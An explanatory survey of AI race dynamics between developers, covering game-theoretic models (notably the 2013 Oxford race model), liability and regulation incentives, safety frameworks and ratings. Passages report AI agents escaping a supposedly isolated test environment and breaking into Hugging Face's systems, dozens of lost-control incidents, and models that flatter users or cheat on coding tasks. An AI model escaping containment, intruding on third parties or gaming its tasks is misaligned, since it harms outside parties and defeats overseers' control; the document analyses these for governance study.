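# Early analyses of AI race dynamics and cooperation on safety between developers

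## Who analysed AI races before 2023, and the ideas they used

In an AI race, several developers compete to be the first to build or release a powerful artificial intelligence system. Safety work takes time, so a developer that fears coming second has a reason to do less of it. Between 2013 and 2022, a fairly small group of academics, and later some people at AI companies, tried to work out when competition would reduce safety work and what could let rivals hold back together. Most of the developers they had in mind were companies and a few were non-profits, and both are usually called "labs".

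In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its safety effort because the others have lowered theirs or probably will. Two AI labs close to releasing similar systems may both prefer to finish testing, but each may skip most of it for fear that the other will release first and take the customers. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), the public summary of a longer paper, gives a similar example of a hypothetical company that deploys an image-recognition model without properly evaluating it in real-world conditions, because it fears that a competitor will reach the niche first. If the competitor reasons the same way, both products reach the public undertested and neither company gains an advantage.

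### The authors and where they worked

The model that later authors keep returning to came from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page technical report, models several teams racing to build the first true AI, each able to get ahead by taking fewer precautions, and calculates how likely the winner is to cause a disaster. The journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2016, so citations of "Armstrong et al. 2016" refer to the same model.

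Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. Its contribution on races was mostly a sense of how much the winner might gain. Bostrom wrote of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that whoever holds it could dominate the world. If labs believe such a lead is possible, coming second is worth very little to them, and taking large risks to win can seem worthwhile.

Worry about AI races reached a wider circle in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, hosted more than a hundred researchers from AI, economics, law and philosophy at Asilomar in California. The meeting produced the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), the fifth of which is that developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". None of the 23 principles explains how to do this. Conn (2017) collected reactions for the institute in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies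 Race to Develop It?*. Susan Craw, an AI professor, expected such cooperation to be "quite difficult to police". Conn also quoted Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI: "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you."

At least one developer, the AI company GoodAI, took up the question at about the same time. It described a workshop on avoiding a dangerous race, meant as a first step towards a public contest for solutions. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership of GoodAI hoped the contest would solve the problem but acknowledged that it might produce only a set of proposals.

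By 2018 the Oxford institute had a Center for the Governance of AI, directed by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. His *AI Governance* (2018) laid out a research agenda for the whole field. Its discussion of races consists mostly of questions, but it defines a technology race as a situation where relative advantage brings large gains, which tempts participants to trade away safety, transparency and other things they value to be ahead.

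OpenAI's paper appeared in July 2019. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, and that their chances of avoiding this depend on how far they trust one another and on what each stands to gain or lose. All three gave OpenAI as their affiliation, so a competitor was describing the incentives of its own industry, its own among them. People inside a lab can see pressures that an Oxford philosopher has to guess at. But an AI company also has an obvious interest in the conclusion that companies can do much of the work of restraint themselves. (The authors do list legal penalties among the useful incentives, and they credit regulation and liability law with keeping older industries safe.)

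In practice they made little use of their view from inside OpenAI. They mention OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to the goal first, and the gradual release of its language model GPT-2. The rest of their evidence comes from economics journals and other industries, and they say almost nothing about how OpenAI decided how long to test a system.

Others shared OpenAI's worry. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, reported on a meeting in San Francisco three weeks earlier, with participants from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. It quotes DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis on the need to avoid a "harmful race to the finish".

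Many of these people knew one another. Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 model, appears in the acknowledgements of both Dafoe's agenda and the OpenAI paper. Dafoe also thanked Brundage and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and later led its rival Anthropic. GovAI (2018), the annual report of Dafoe's centre, lists the Future of Life Institute among the centre's funders. The texts of 2018 and 2019 repeat the 2013 report's warning about races, but the idea seems to have spread within a small circle, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if three separate groups had reached it independently.

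Academics in Teesside, Lisbon and Brussels, further from that circle, used evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread when players copy whichever ones succeed. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019) complained that hardly anyone had modelled AI races. They credited the 2013 model but noted that it left out how teams adapt over time and what rewards or penalties might do. In their own model, published later that year in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers choose between safe and unsafe work over many rounds. This line of research continues with *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which describes a game with human players in which those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

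### One payoff table, and a second with one payoff changed

Game theorists write a choice like that of the two labs as a payoff table. Each row is something the first player can do, each column is something the second can do, and the cells hold what each of them gets. Askell and colleagues use such a table with letters in place of numbers. In their vocabulary a lab "cooperates" if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development and "defects" if it fails to. A lab can therefore cooperate while competing as hard as it likes on everything else. With invented numbers, where higher is better and lab A's payoff comes first, the table might look like this:

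| | Lab B tests fully | Lab B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A ships early** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B tests, lab A gets 3 by testing and 4 by shipping early. If lab B ships early, lab A gets 0 by testing and 1 by shipping early. Lab A does better by shipping early in both cases, and so does lab B, so they end up with 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each get a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet.

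Both labs shipping early is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. If lab A went back to full testing by itself, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Armstrong and colleagues took the Nash equilibrium as the solution of their model, and suggested that real teams might reach one by repeatedly cutting safety a little in response to each other's cuts.

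If customers or courts punish undertested products, the payoff for a lab that ships early against a careful rival could fall from 4 to 2, with the other payoffs unchanged.

| | Lab B tests fully | Lab B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Lab A ships early** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B tests, lab A now does best by testing too (3 against 2). If lab B ships early, lab A still does best by shipping early (1 against 0). Both labs testing and both labs shipping early are therefore equilibria, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. This is a stag hunt, or assurance game. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, and each will go after the hare if he doubts that the other will keep hunting the stag. It matters which table better describes AI labs, because in the prisoner's dilemma something has to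 change the payoffs before testing makes sense, whereas in the stag hunt it may be enough for each lab to have good reason to believe that the other is testing.

Askell and colleagues call a race to the bottom a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting. Their definition is deliberately looser than that of the social theorist Jon Elster, who required that defecting be better for each party "regardless of what others do". Elster's definition fits the prisoner's dilemma but excludes the stag hunt. Askell and colleagues require only that defecting be better given what each party expects of the others, so two labs in a stag hunt that distrust each other also have a collective action problem. Some collective action problems benefit outsiders, as when a price war between sellers lowers prices for their customers,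 but in a race to the bottom on safety the public loses along with the companies.

In the stag hunt in the second table, a lab that likes the safe outcome best will still ship early if it expects its rival to, and appeals to its conscience would do little to change that expectation. A common moral reading of races leaves this out. The psychologist Joshua Greene, for example, told Conn that cutting corners on safety is "really just an act of selfishness", a private good put ahead of the public one, which may be true of some labs.

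### Who bears the harm, and what first place is worth

Greene's remark fits better with the concept of an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who cause it or pay for it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. A lab that would pay for only part of the damage its system could do has a reason to test too little, even without competitors. Externalities and competition are therefore separate causes of inadequate testing, and fixing one can leave the other in place. Dafoe describes catastrophic risks from AI in general as externalities that are unusually hard to manage, because the harm would cross borders and affect later generations.

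How hard labs race depends on the first-mover advantage, the extra gain from being first to develop or sell a technology. Askell and colleagues list its usual sources: the first company can patent its invention or keep it secret, make it hard for users to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before others do. They also concede that the advantage may not exist. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and will know more about the market and the rules, and some business scholars think latecomers do better more often than not. Askell and colleagues accept that if this holds for AI, speed is worth less and the argument for a race to the bottom weakens. They present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate gain.

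In the 2013 model, the race ends when one team builds the first AI. Askell and colleagues considered the case for a definite end point speculative. They thought AI development might instead be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead but none wins permanently, much as a chip maker can lead for one generation and then have to earn the lead again. Because the same labs would compete again at every release, they would have time to build trust or punish a breach, whereas a lab cheated in a race with a single finish has no later round in which to retaliate. However, labs in a perpetual race would always be under some pressure to hurry.

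Askell and colleagues thought that even a perpetual race would push safety down, provided that several companies are in contention and no leader is entrenched. They noted that a leader who is far ahead has less reason to give up safety for speed. Dafoe was less certain that close races are more dangerous. He called the idea plausible but asked whether it was robust, citing a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which the race is most intense when the racers are far apart.

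### Companies and states

Payoff tables apply equally well to governments and companies, and much early writing switches between the two without saying so. The Asilomar principles treat them separately. The fifth, on cutting corners, is about companies, while the eighteenth says that the world should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2017) explained the difference in a note to its discussion of the eighteenth. Askell and colleagues wrote about private companies and left open how government-led development would differ. Dafoe put most of his questions about races under international security.

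One large difference between companies and states is that companies are usually subject to a government. Courts can make them pay for damage and regulators can set a minimum standard, although Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can move abroad to escape national rules. No similar authority governs states. In their research agenda, Han and colleagues cite climate and fisheries treaties as evidence that it is hard to monitor states and make them keep their commitments.

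States compete over security as well as money. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that combines features of a patent race, such as uncertainty and the gain from being first, with the security dilemma of nuclear arms races, in which a state must weigh its power against the risk of catastrophe. But Han and colleagues, citing the 2016 journal version of the Oxford model, observe that a nuclear power is generally in no direct danger from its own arsenal, whereas an AI developer may be in danger from its own system. Dafoe expected that once AI gave states a strategic military benefit, security would dominate economic considerations, or at least heavily shape them.

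## Whether markets, liability and regulation pay labs for safety

Even a company without rivals has reasons to make its products safe, because unsafe products can drive away customers, damage its reputation, and lead to lawsuits or new regulation. Askell and colleagues examine how well these incentives work for AI before they consider competition. If safety is profitable enough, a lab gains little by cutting it, even in a race.

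Askell and colleagues' idea of responsible development covers more than testing. A responsible lab also studies the likely social effects of a system before release, waits until it has shown that the public is not at risk, and gives up projects that cannot meet a high standard. This takes time and money and may make the product less attractive. Their examples are a self-driving car with a speed limit and a facial recognition system that a company declines to build because it would threaten civil liberties. They think higher sales and avoided lawsuits may never repay such costs.

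### What makes safety pay

In the standard economic account, companies have a reason to invest in safety when both they and their buyers know how safe a product is. Suppose a car maker knows how often its brakes fail, and buyers can find out before they buy or from news of accidents. Buyers who care about brakes will avoid the car or pay less for it, and the damage to the maker's reputation will hurt sales of its next model. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years will weigh these losses against the cost of better brakes. In the ideal case, where the market works well and both sides have perfect information, the company spends as much on safety as is best for society.

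Real buyers don't know everything about a product's safety, companies sometimes misjudge their own products, and some managers handle risk badly. Product liability law helps by making a company pay the people it injures. Regulation can force the company to publish what it knows, or to meet a minimum standard before it sells anything. Regulation can therefore stop a sale before anybody is hurt, whereas lost sales and court awards come only afterward.

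Some companies ask for regulation themselves, as Microsoft did for facial recognition. A company that builds in protections against misuse pays their full cost, but most of the people who would be spied on through misuse are not its customers.

Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They use this assumption as a worst case, because they think a company's other motives rarely push against responsible development. They don't believe it, and they warn that it can become true if people keep assuming it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, are less charitable and list "corporate indifference", where companies accept known risks when profits are at stake, among the things that make AI risks worse. A founder may also favour speed for a reason other than profit, because he is convinced that the world will be safer if his own lab wins.

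### Why each incentive may be weaker for AI

Buyers have little ability to judge the safety of a complex AI model, much as airline passengers cannot judge the software that helps fly the plane. Neural networks, which underlie most modern AI, are hard to explain even for the people who build them. Buyers who cannot tell a safe model from a risky one won't pay more for the safe one. They could wait to see which models fail, but someone has to suffer those failures first. Askell and colleagues expect irreversible or catastrophic failures to become more likely as systems grow more capable and people rely on them in more places.

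A lab may not know much more than its customers about how safe its system is. Nobody can try every possible input to a large model, so a lab can honestly believe its system is safe and release it too early. A regulator with the same limited knowledge may set rules that are too strict or too lax.

Many of the people whom an AI system can hurt never chose to use it. When a court buys a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, the defendant suffers from its errors. People not yet born can also be harmed, and they cannot sue or boycott anyone. Other harms are too diffuse for anyone to sue over. If AI-generated text makes people trust online sources less, it is hard to say which company should compensate whom, or for how much.

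Liability also gives a lab too little reason to prevent damage that exceeds the lab's worth, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Askell and colleagues mention this weakness in a footnote, though it may be the most important one for catastrophic risks. For example, if a lab worth $50 billion has a new system with a 1 in 100 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage (invented numbers), the expected damage is $10 billion. But the lab can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. Society would gain from a $2 billion safeguard that removed the danger, but the lab would lose money by installing it. Insurance doesn't solve this if the damage is also more than the insurer can pay.

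Regulation could fill the gap, but in 2019 very little of it was aimed at AI. Askell and colleagues thought it would be hard to get right because regulators would need to understand the technology in detail. They cited research suggesting that bad rules can discourage innovation or even add to the danger. Slow rules might also come too late to prevent harm, since trading algorithms have already caused market crashes faster than any person could react.

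Askell and colleagues' most speculative argument is about sudden progress. If one lab jumped years ahead of the others, it might gain so much power over competitors that customers' opinions of its product would hardly matter. Courts could punish an accident only if it was not catastrophic, the law had kept up, and someone could enforce the judgment. Askell and colleagues conclude that oversight before release would probably do more than lawsuits afterwards in such a case. Very fast progress without a sudden jump could cause similar trouble.

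Events have partly supported them on the speed of the law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control rules to order the suspension of Anthropic's new model Fable 5 within days of its release. A government can evidently act fast with powers it already has. But the order cited national security, and a lab that fears a sudden suspension still doesn't know how much testing would be enough to avoid one.

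These are all reasons the incentives might be weak. Askell and colleagues had no figures on what labs spent on safety or what an extra month of testing cost them, so they could not show how weak the incentives were in practice.

### Drug makers and latecomers

Drug makers race to sell new kinds of medicine because the first company to do so can earn a great deal, but they cannot sell a drug if they skip its trials. Askell and colleagues raise the industry as an objection to the claim that competition and weak incentives push safety down, since drug makers might be expected to race to the bottom too. They answer that older industries bear more of the cost of their own failures, because regulation, liability, the market and the industry's own rules have together raised the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept.

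This explanation is plausible, and it makes the problem look fixable. Askell and colleagues offer it as the best one but don't test it, and they allow for others in a footnote. Trying to build a big technical lead may be a poor strategy in most races, or something nobody has identified may make cutting safety unattractive. Either could also be true of AI, in which case there would be less to fix.

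They also concede that late movers may often win, which supports the same conclusion. A lab that can arrive six months later and still do well can spend those six months on testing. The 2026 market gives this some support. In the third quarter Anthropic, the younger company, reported revenue of about $17 billion, while OpenAI took in about $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two have calculated revenue differently in the past, so the gap is approximate. Anthropic was also founded later but may not have been late with the products that put it ahead. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) attributes its lead partly to a popular coding tool.

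### What aviation shows

Will Hunt, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for a race to the bottom in aviation, where companies compete hard and failures kill people. For *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), he interviewed people who work in the industry and studied where it was using automation. Gupta (2020) reports in *Research summary* that Hunt found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety, and preliminary signs of a gentle race to the top. Companies were using AI to plan routes and predict when parts would need maintenance, but had not given it full control of the flight. Makers of military avionics were even more cautious.

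Profit margins in aviation are very thin, so companies ought to be strongly tempted to save on safety. They seem to resist largely because a failure can hurt them so badly. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX led to massive fines, lost contracts and lasting damage to the company's reputation. A crash can also frighten passengers away from the whole industry. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus retracted it. Aviation companies admit mistakes to one another and share a high safety standard, and they discourage competition over who is safer. Their example counts against the hope that AI labs will compete on safety.

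In an opinion article for Fortune (2020), Hunt gave another reason for their caution. Britain's air traffic control provider wanted to use AI to tell controllers when a runway was clear, and its biggest obstacle was the lack of safety rules for such a system. Aviation certification involves analysing every possible input and output, which is impossible for many AI models. Boeing and Airbus hesitated to invest seriously because they couldn't be sure that their products would satisfy future rules. A gap in the rules therefore tends to keep an aviation product off the market, whereas a lab can release a chatbot that no rules cover.

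Because of this difference, Hunt's findings support the answer about drug makers better than they support trust in the market. He studied whether AI would tempt companies already under strict regulation to be careless, so his findings are poor evidence of how a software company behaves without such regulation.

Aviation also became safe slowly. About 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began, but over the past five years the risk of dying on a US airline was almost zero (Higgins 2025, *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*). The industry could learn from its crashes because, even after the worst ones, investigators could find the cause and other companies could fix it. Labs can learn from small accidents in the same way, but nobody could rely on that method for the irreversible failures that worry Askell and colleagues.

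### The race to the top

Some people in the industry think that competition can raise safety standards. Customers want systems they can rely on, so a lab with better safeguards should win business, and its rivals should then have to match it. Anthropic expressed an early version of this hope in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required Anthropic to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Under such a rule, a lab needs safety research to keep going, and the lab with the best safety research could be the fastest. Anthropic hoped that if all the leading labs adopted the rule, it would create a "race to the top" in which "competitive incentives are directly channeled into solving safety problems".

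Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the policy at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center and said Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a policy. A colleague who introduced the remarks online hoped that companies and countries would build on one another's versions.

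Customers do push labs to fix some faults. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, which is sceptical of the idea overall, cites a chief executive who promised on a Sunday that fixes for an unpopular model were on the way, some of them that same day. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic both had models that behaved in untrustworthy ways, and once either company found a fix, the other would be under pressure to find one too. Users met these faults every day. Customers who notice that a model flatters them or cheats on a coding task can complain or leave, but they have no way of noticing that it would help with a biological weapon in rare circumstances, or that its maker keeps it in an insecure test environment.

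The best example of rivals copying a safety practice is the safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published their own, according to the Future of Life Institute. Imitation and government pressure may both explain part of this. The labs were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, and the institute also tracks which companies signed voluntary commitments at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Law alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Mistral, which is based in the EU, had no full framework.

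Safety frameworks have spread, but according to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain limits. Those promises were supposed to turn competition into safety research. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to halt a dangerous model in cases where a competitor had already released a similar one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the reviewers' ratings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable alternative.

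Some large customers want fewer safeguards, so a lab's restrictions give them a reason to buy elsewhere. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. The institute's report also describes how four labs that had once banned military uses, including Anthropic, reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships.

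### Whether ratings reward the safer labs

If buyers cannot judge safety themselves, someone else might do it for them. The Future of Life Institute (2026) publishes its ratings partly for this purpose. It hopes that comparable grades will affect labs' reputations enough to offset the commercial pressure to neglect safety. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine labs on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to the protection of whistleblowers. The last column below gives the grade for "existential safety", which covers a lab's plans and research for preventing the most extreme risks.

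| Lab | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not rated | F | F |

Of the eight labs with grades in both editions, one rose, four fell and three stayed the same. A general race to the top should have raised more grades. However, part of the decline may be due to two indicators the institute added between the editions, on major safety incidents and on military use. Over a longer period, the leaders have improved a little on existential safety. In the summer 2025 ratings for that category, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, Anthropic had a D, Google DeepMind a D- and OpenAI an F. The other four labs in that edition had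 Fs and still had them a year later.

The Future of Life Institute's grades depend on the reviewers' judgment, and the institute has its own views about the remedy for low grades. Its president, Max Tegmark, blamed the poor results of December 2025 on a lack of regulation (Fortune, 2025). The ratings do seem to prompt companies to disclose some information. Five leading companies answered the survey for that edition, which the institute welcomed.

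It is less clear that buyers can use the grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use, since they also cover governance and transparency. A bank that wants a model to answer customers' questions cannot tell from a C+ how often the model will give a dangerous answer. Anthropic had the best grade and, by the third quarter of 2026, more revenue than OpenAI. This is consistent with a race to the top, but a good coding tool would explain its sales equally well.

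### What the Hugging Face incident cost OpenAI

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment during a security test. They had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. This was a much harsher test of the market, because it gave customers and courts an unusually public reason to punish unsafe development.

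Hugging Face was a third party, so the harm was largely an externality. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says the intruders reached five of Hugging Face's customer datasets, while OpenAI maintained that its own customers' data and its commercial services were unaffected. A business that paid for ChatGPT had lost nothing and had no immediate reason to stop using it.

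Hugging Face, the victim, wanted $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done as compensation, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). Paying in full would have cost OpenAI about 1% of its revenue for the quarter, or less than one day's sales. OpenAI also gave up some time by pausing part of its training for two weeks, as it announced in August.

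Legal consequences came later, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued on 16 November. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and wants a judge to order changes. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Such a culture is close to what the theory of a race to the bottom would predict, but this is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and no court has ruled on it. OpenAI replied that every major lab had identified the same problem and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. If every major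 lab did have the problem, customers who wanted to switch to a safer one might not have found any.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office of more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each case as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant, which OpenAI earned every few minutes that quarter. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, and the state also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct. The total could be large, but it is not yet known.

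Plaintiffs are also using product liability against OpenAI for more ordinary harms. Florida sued the company over ChatGPT in June 2026, before the incident, for negligence and strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness). It asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Families have sued OpenAI and Google for wrongful death after users killed themselves. These cases are easier for courts to handle than claims about a small chance of a catastrophe because they have identifiable victims.

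Customers may also have known little about the incidents in the California case. OpenAI had made public only 27 of the 80 or more incidents it described to investigators, according to the complaint as SGGP relays it from NBC News. If that is accurate, even a careful buyer who followed the news would have known of roughly a third of them at most, and the rest emerged only through a state investigation.

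OpenAI's revenue gives no sign that customers left in large numbers. It rose by nearly 50% in the quarter of the incident, about as fast as Anthropic's, and The Straits Times credits new models, lower prices and agents that automate work. PYMNTS reports that the number of paying ChatGPT customers rose slightly, to about 100 million. These figures come from unnamed people or from accounts of a private investor call, and they don't isolate the effect of the incident, without which revenue might have grown faster. Other estimates have also been unstable. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that an estimate of OpenAI's annualised revenue (a projection of yearly sales from current business) fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of a different accounting treatment.

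OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn. At the end of November it was still about $50 billion on an annualised basis, as it had been two months before, and nearly 20% below the company's forecast, according to unnamed people in the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). They attributed much of this to the disappointing launch of a new model, GPT-6.2. Sales had surged in September, only two months after the break-in, when OpenAI released GPT-6, which users liked.

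## The 2013 model of how a race lowers safety

Armstrong and colleagues left customers, courts and regulators out of their 2013 model. A careless team faces no penalty except the disaster it may cause, so the model isolates the effect of racing on precautions. Most of the results are what one would expect, but Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race tends to become more dangerous as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

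### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, which stands for the talent, money and other resources that let it work fast. Each team's capability is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. If that level is s, the AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

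Going from no precautions to complete safety lowers a team's score by exactly one point, so µ should be judged relative to one. If µ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than three points on average, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.1, even the weakest team can beat the strongest by being slightly more careless.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity towards each other. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

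Despite its name, enmity (e) depends as much on how bad a team thinks a disaster would be as on how much it dislikes its rivals. Suppose a team values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −9. Losing is then one point worse than winning and a disaster is ten points worse, so e is 0.1. If the team comes to think a disaster would be even worse, e falls, even if the team likes its rivals no better than before.

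### How careful each team will be

To find the Nash equilibrium, Armstrong and colleagues work out what a team gains and loses by cutting its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, while the other teams keep theirs. The team becomes more likely to win, but a disaster becomes more likely if it does. In equilibrium, the gain and the loss are equal.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams are in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. Cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the extra risk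 matters only if the team wins. Setting the two equal gives s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's, its safety level can depend on x. The strongest team wins, since no team would behave in a way that made extra capability a handicap. A team therefore wins if all n − 1 others are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing the gain from a small cut against the loss, and cancelling what appears on both sides, leaves

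s(x) · e(n − 1) = x · (1 − s′(x)),

where s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is a straight line, s(x) = x/k, with k = en − e + 1. Stronger teams are more careful, and any team with a capability of k or more takes full precautions.

When all the teams know everyone's capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its margin over the runner-up, Δ, and on the enmity between teams, e. The runner-up can overtake by taking few enough precautions, so the leader must choose a safety level that makes overtaking not worth it. If the leader chooses s, the runner-up has to go below s − Δ to win, and winning is then worth slightly less than s − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, or equivalently, s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is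 at least e. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives the runner-up's safety level, which is 1 − e times the leader's, so with an enmity of 1 the runner-up takes no precautions and still loses.

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall probability of disaster.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
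|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability, x | x/k | 1 − (n × µ)/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

### A worked example

With µ = 2, the best possible team is ahead of the worst possible team by twice the price of complete safety. The formulas then give these probabilities of disaster:

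| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44.4% | 45.2% |

In every row, the risk rises as the teams know more. The 0% risk for two teams with an enmity of 1 would rise if µ were any lower, because µ = 2 is the lowest value at which they take full precautions. With µ = 1.8, the risk would be 10%.

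The risk in individual races can differ a lot from the average. Suppose two labs with an enmity of 1 have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2. If neither knows either capability, both take full precautions and the stronger lab wins safely. If each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.6, and the stronger lab wins with a 20% risk of disaster. If both know both capabilities, the leader has a margin of 0.4, so it chooses a safety level of only 0.4, and the risk is 60%. But if the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.3, the leader takes a 10% risk when it knows only its own capability, and no risk when it also knows its rival's.

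### Why knowledge usually raises the risk, and when it doesn't

A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety. With two teams, a small cut adds the same amount to the chance of winning whether the team is strong or weak, but the extra danger matters only if the team wins, which a weak team seldom does. Even the strongest possible team doesn't offset this by becoming safer when it learns its strength, because a rival just behind it could win if the team took more care.

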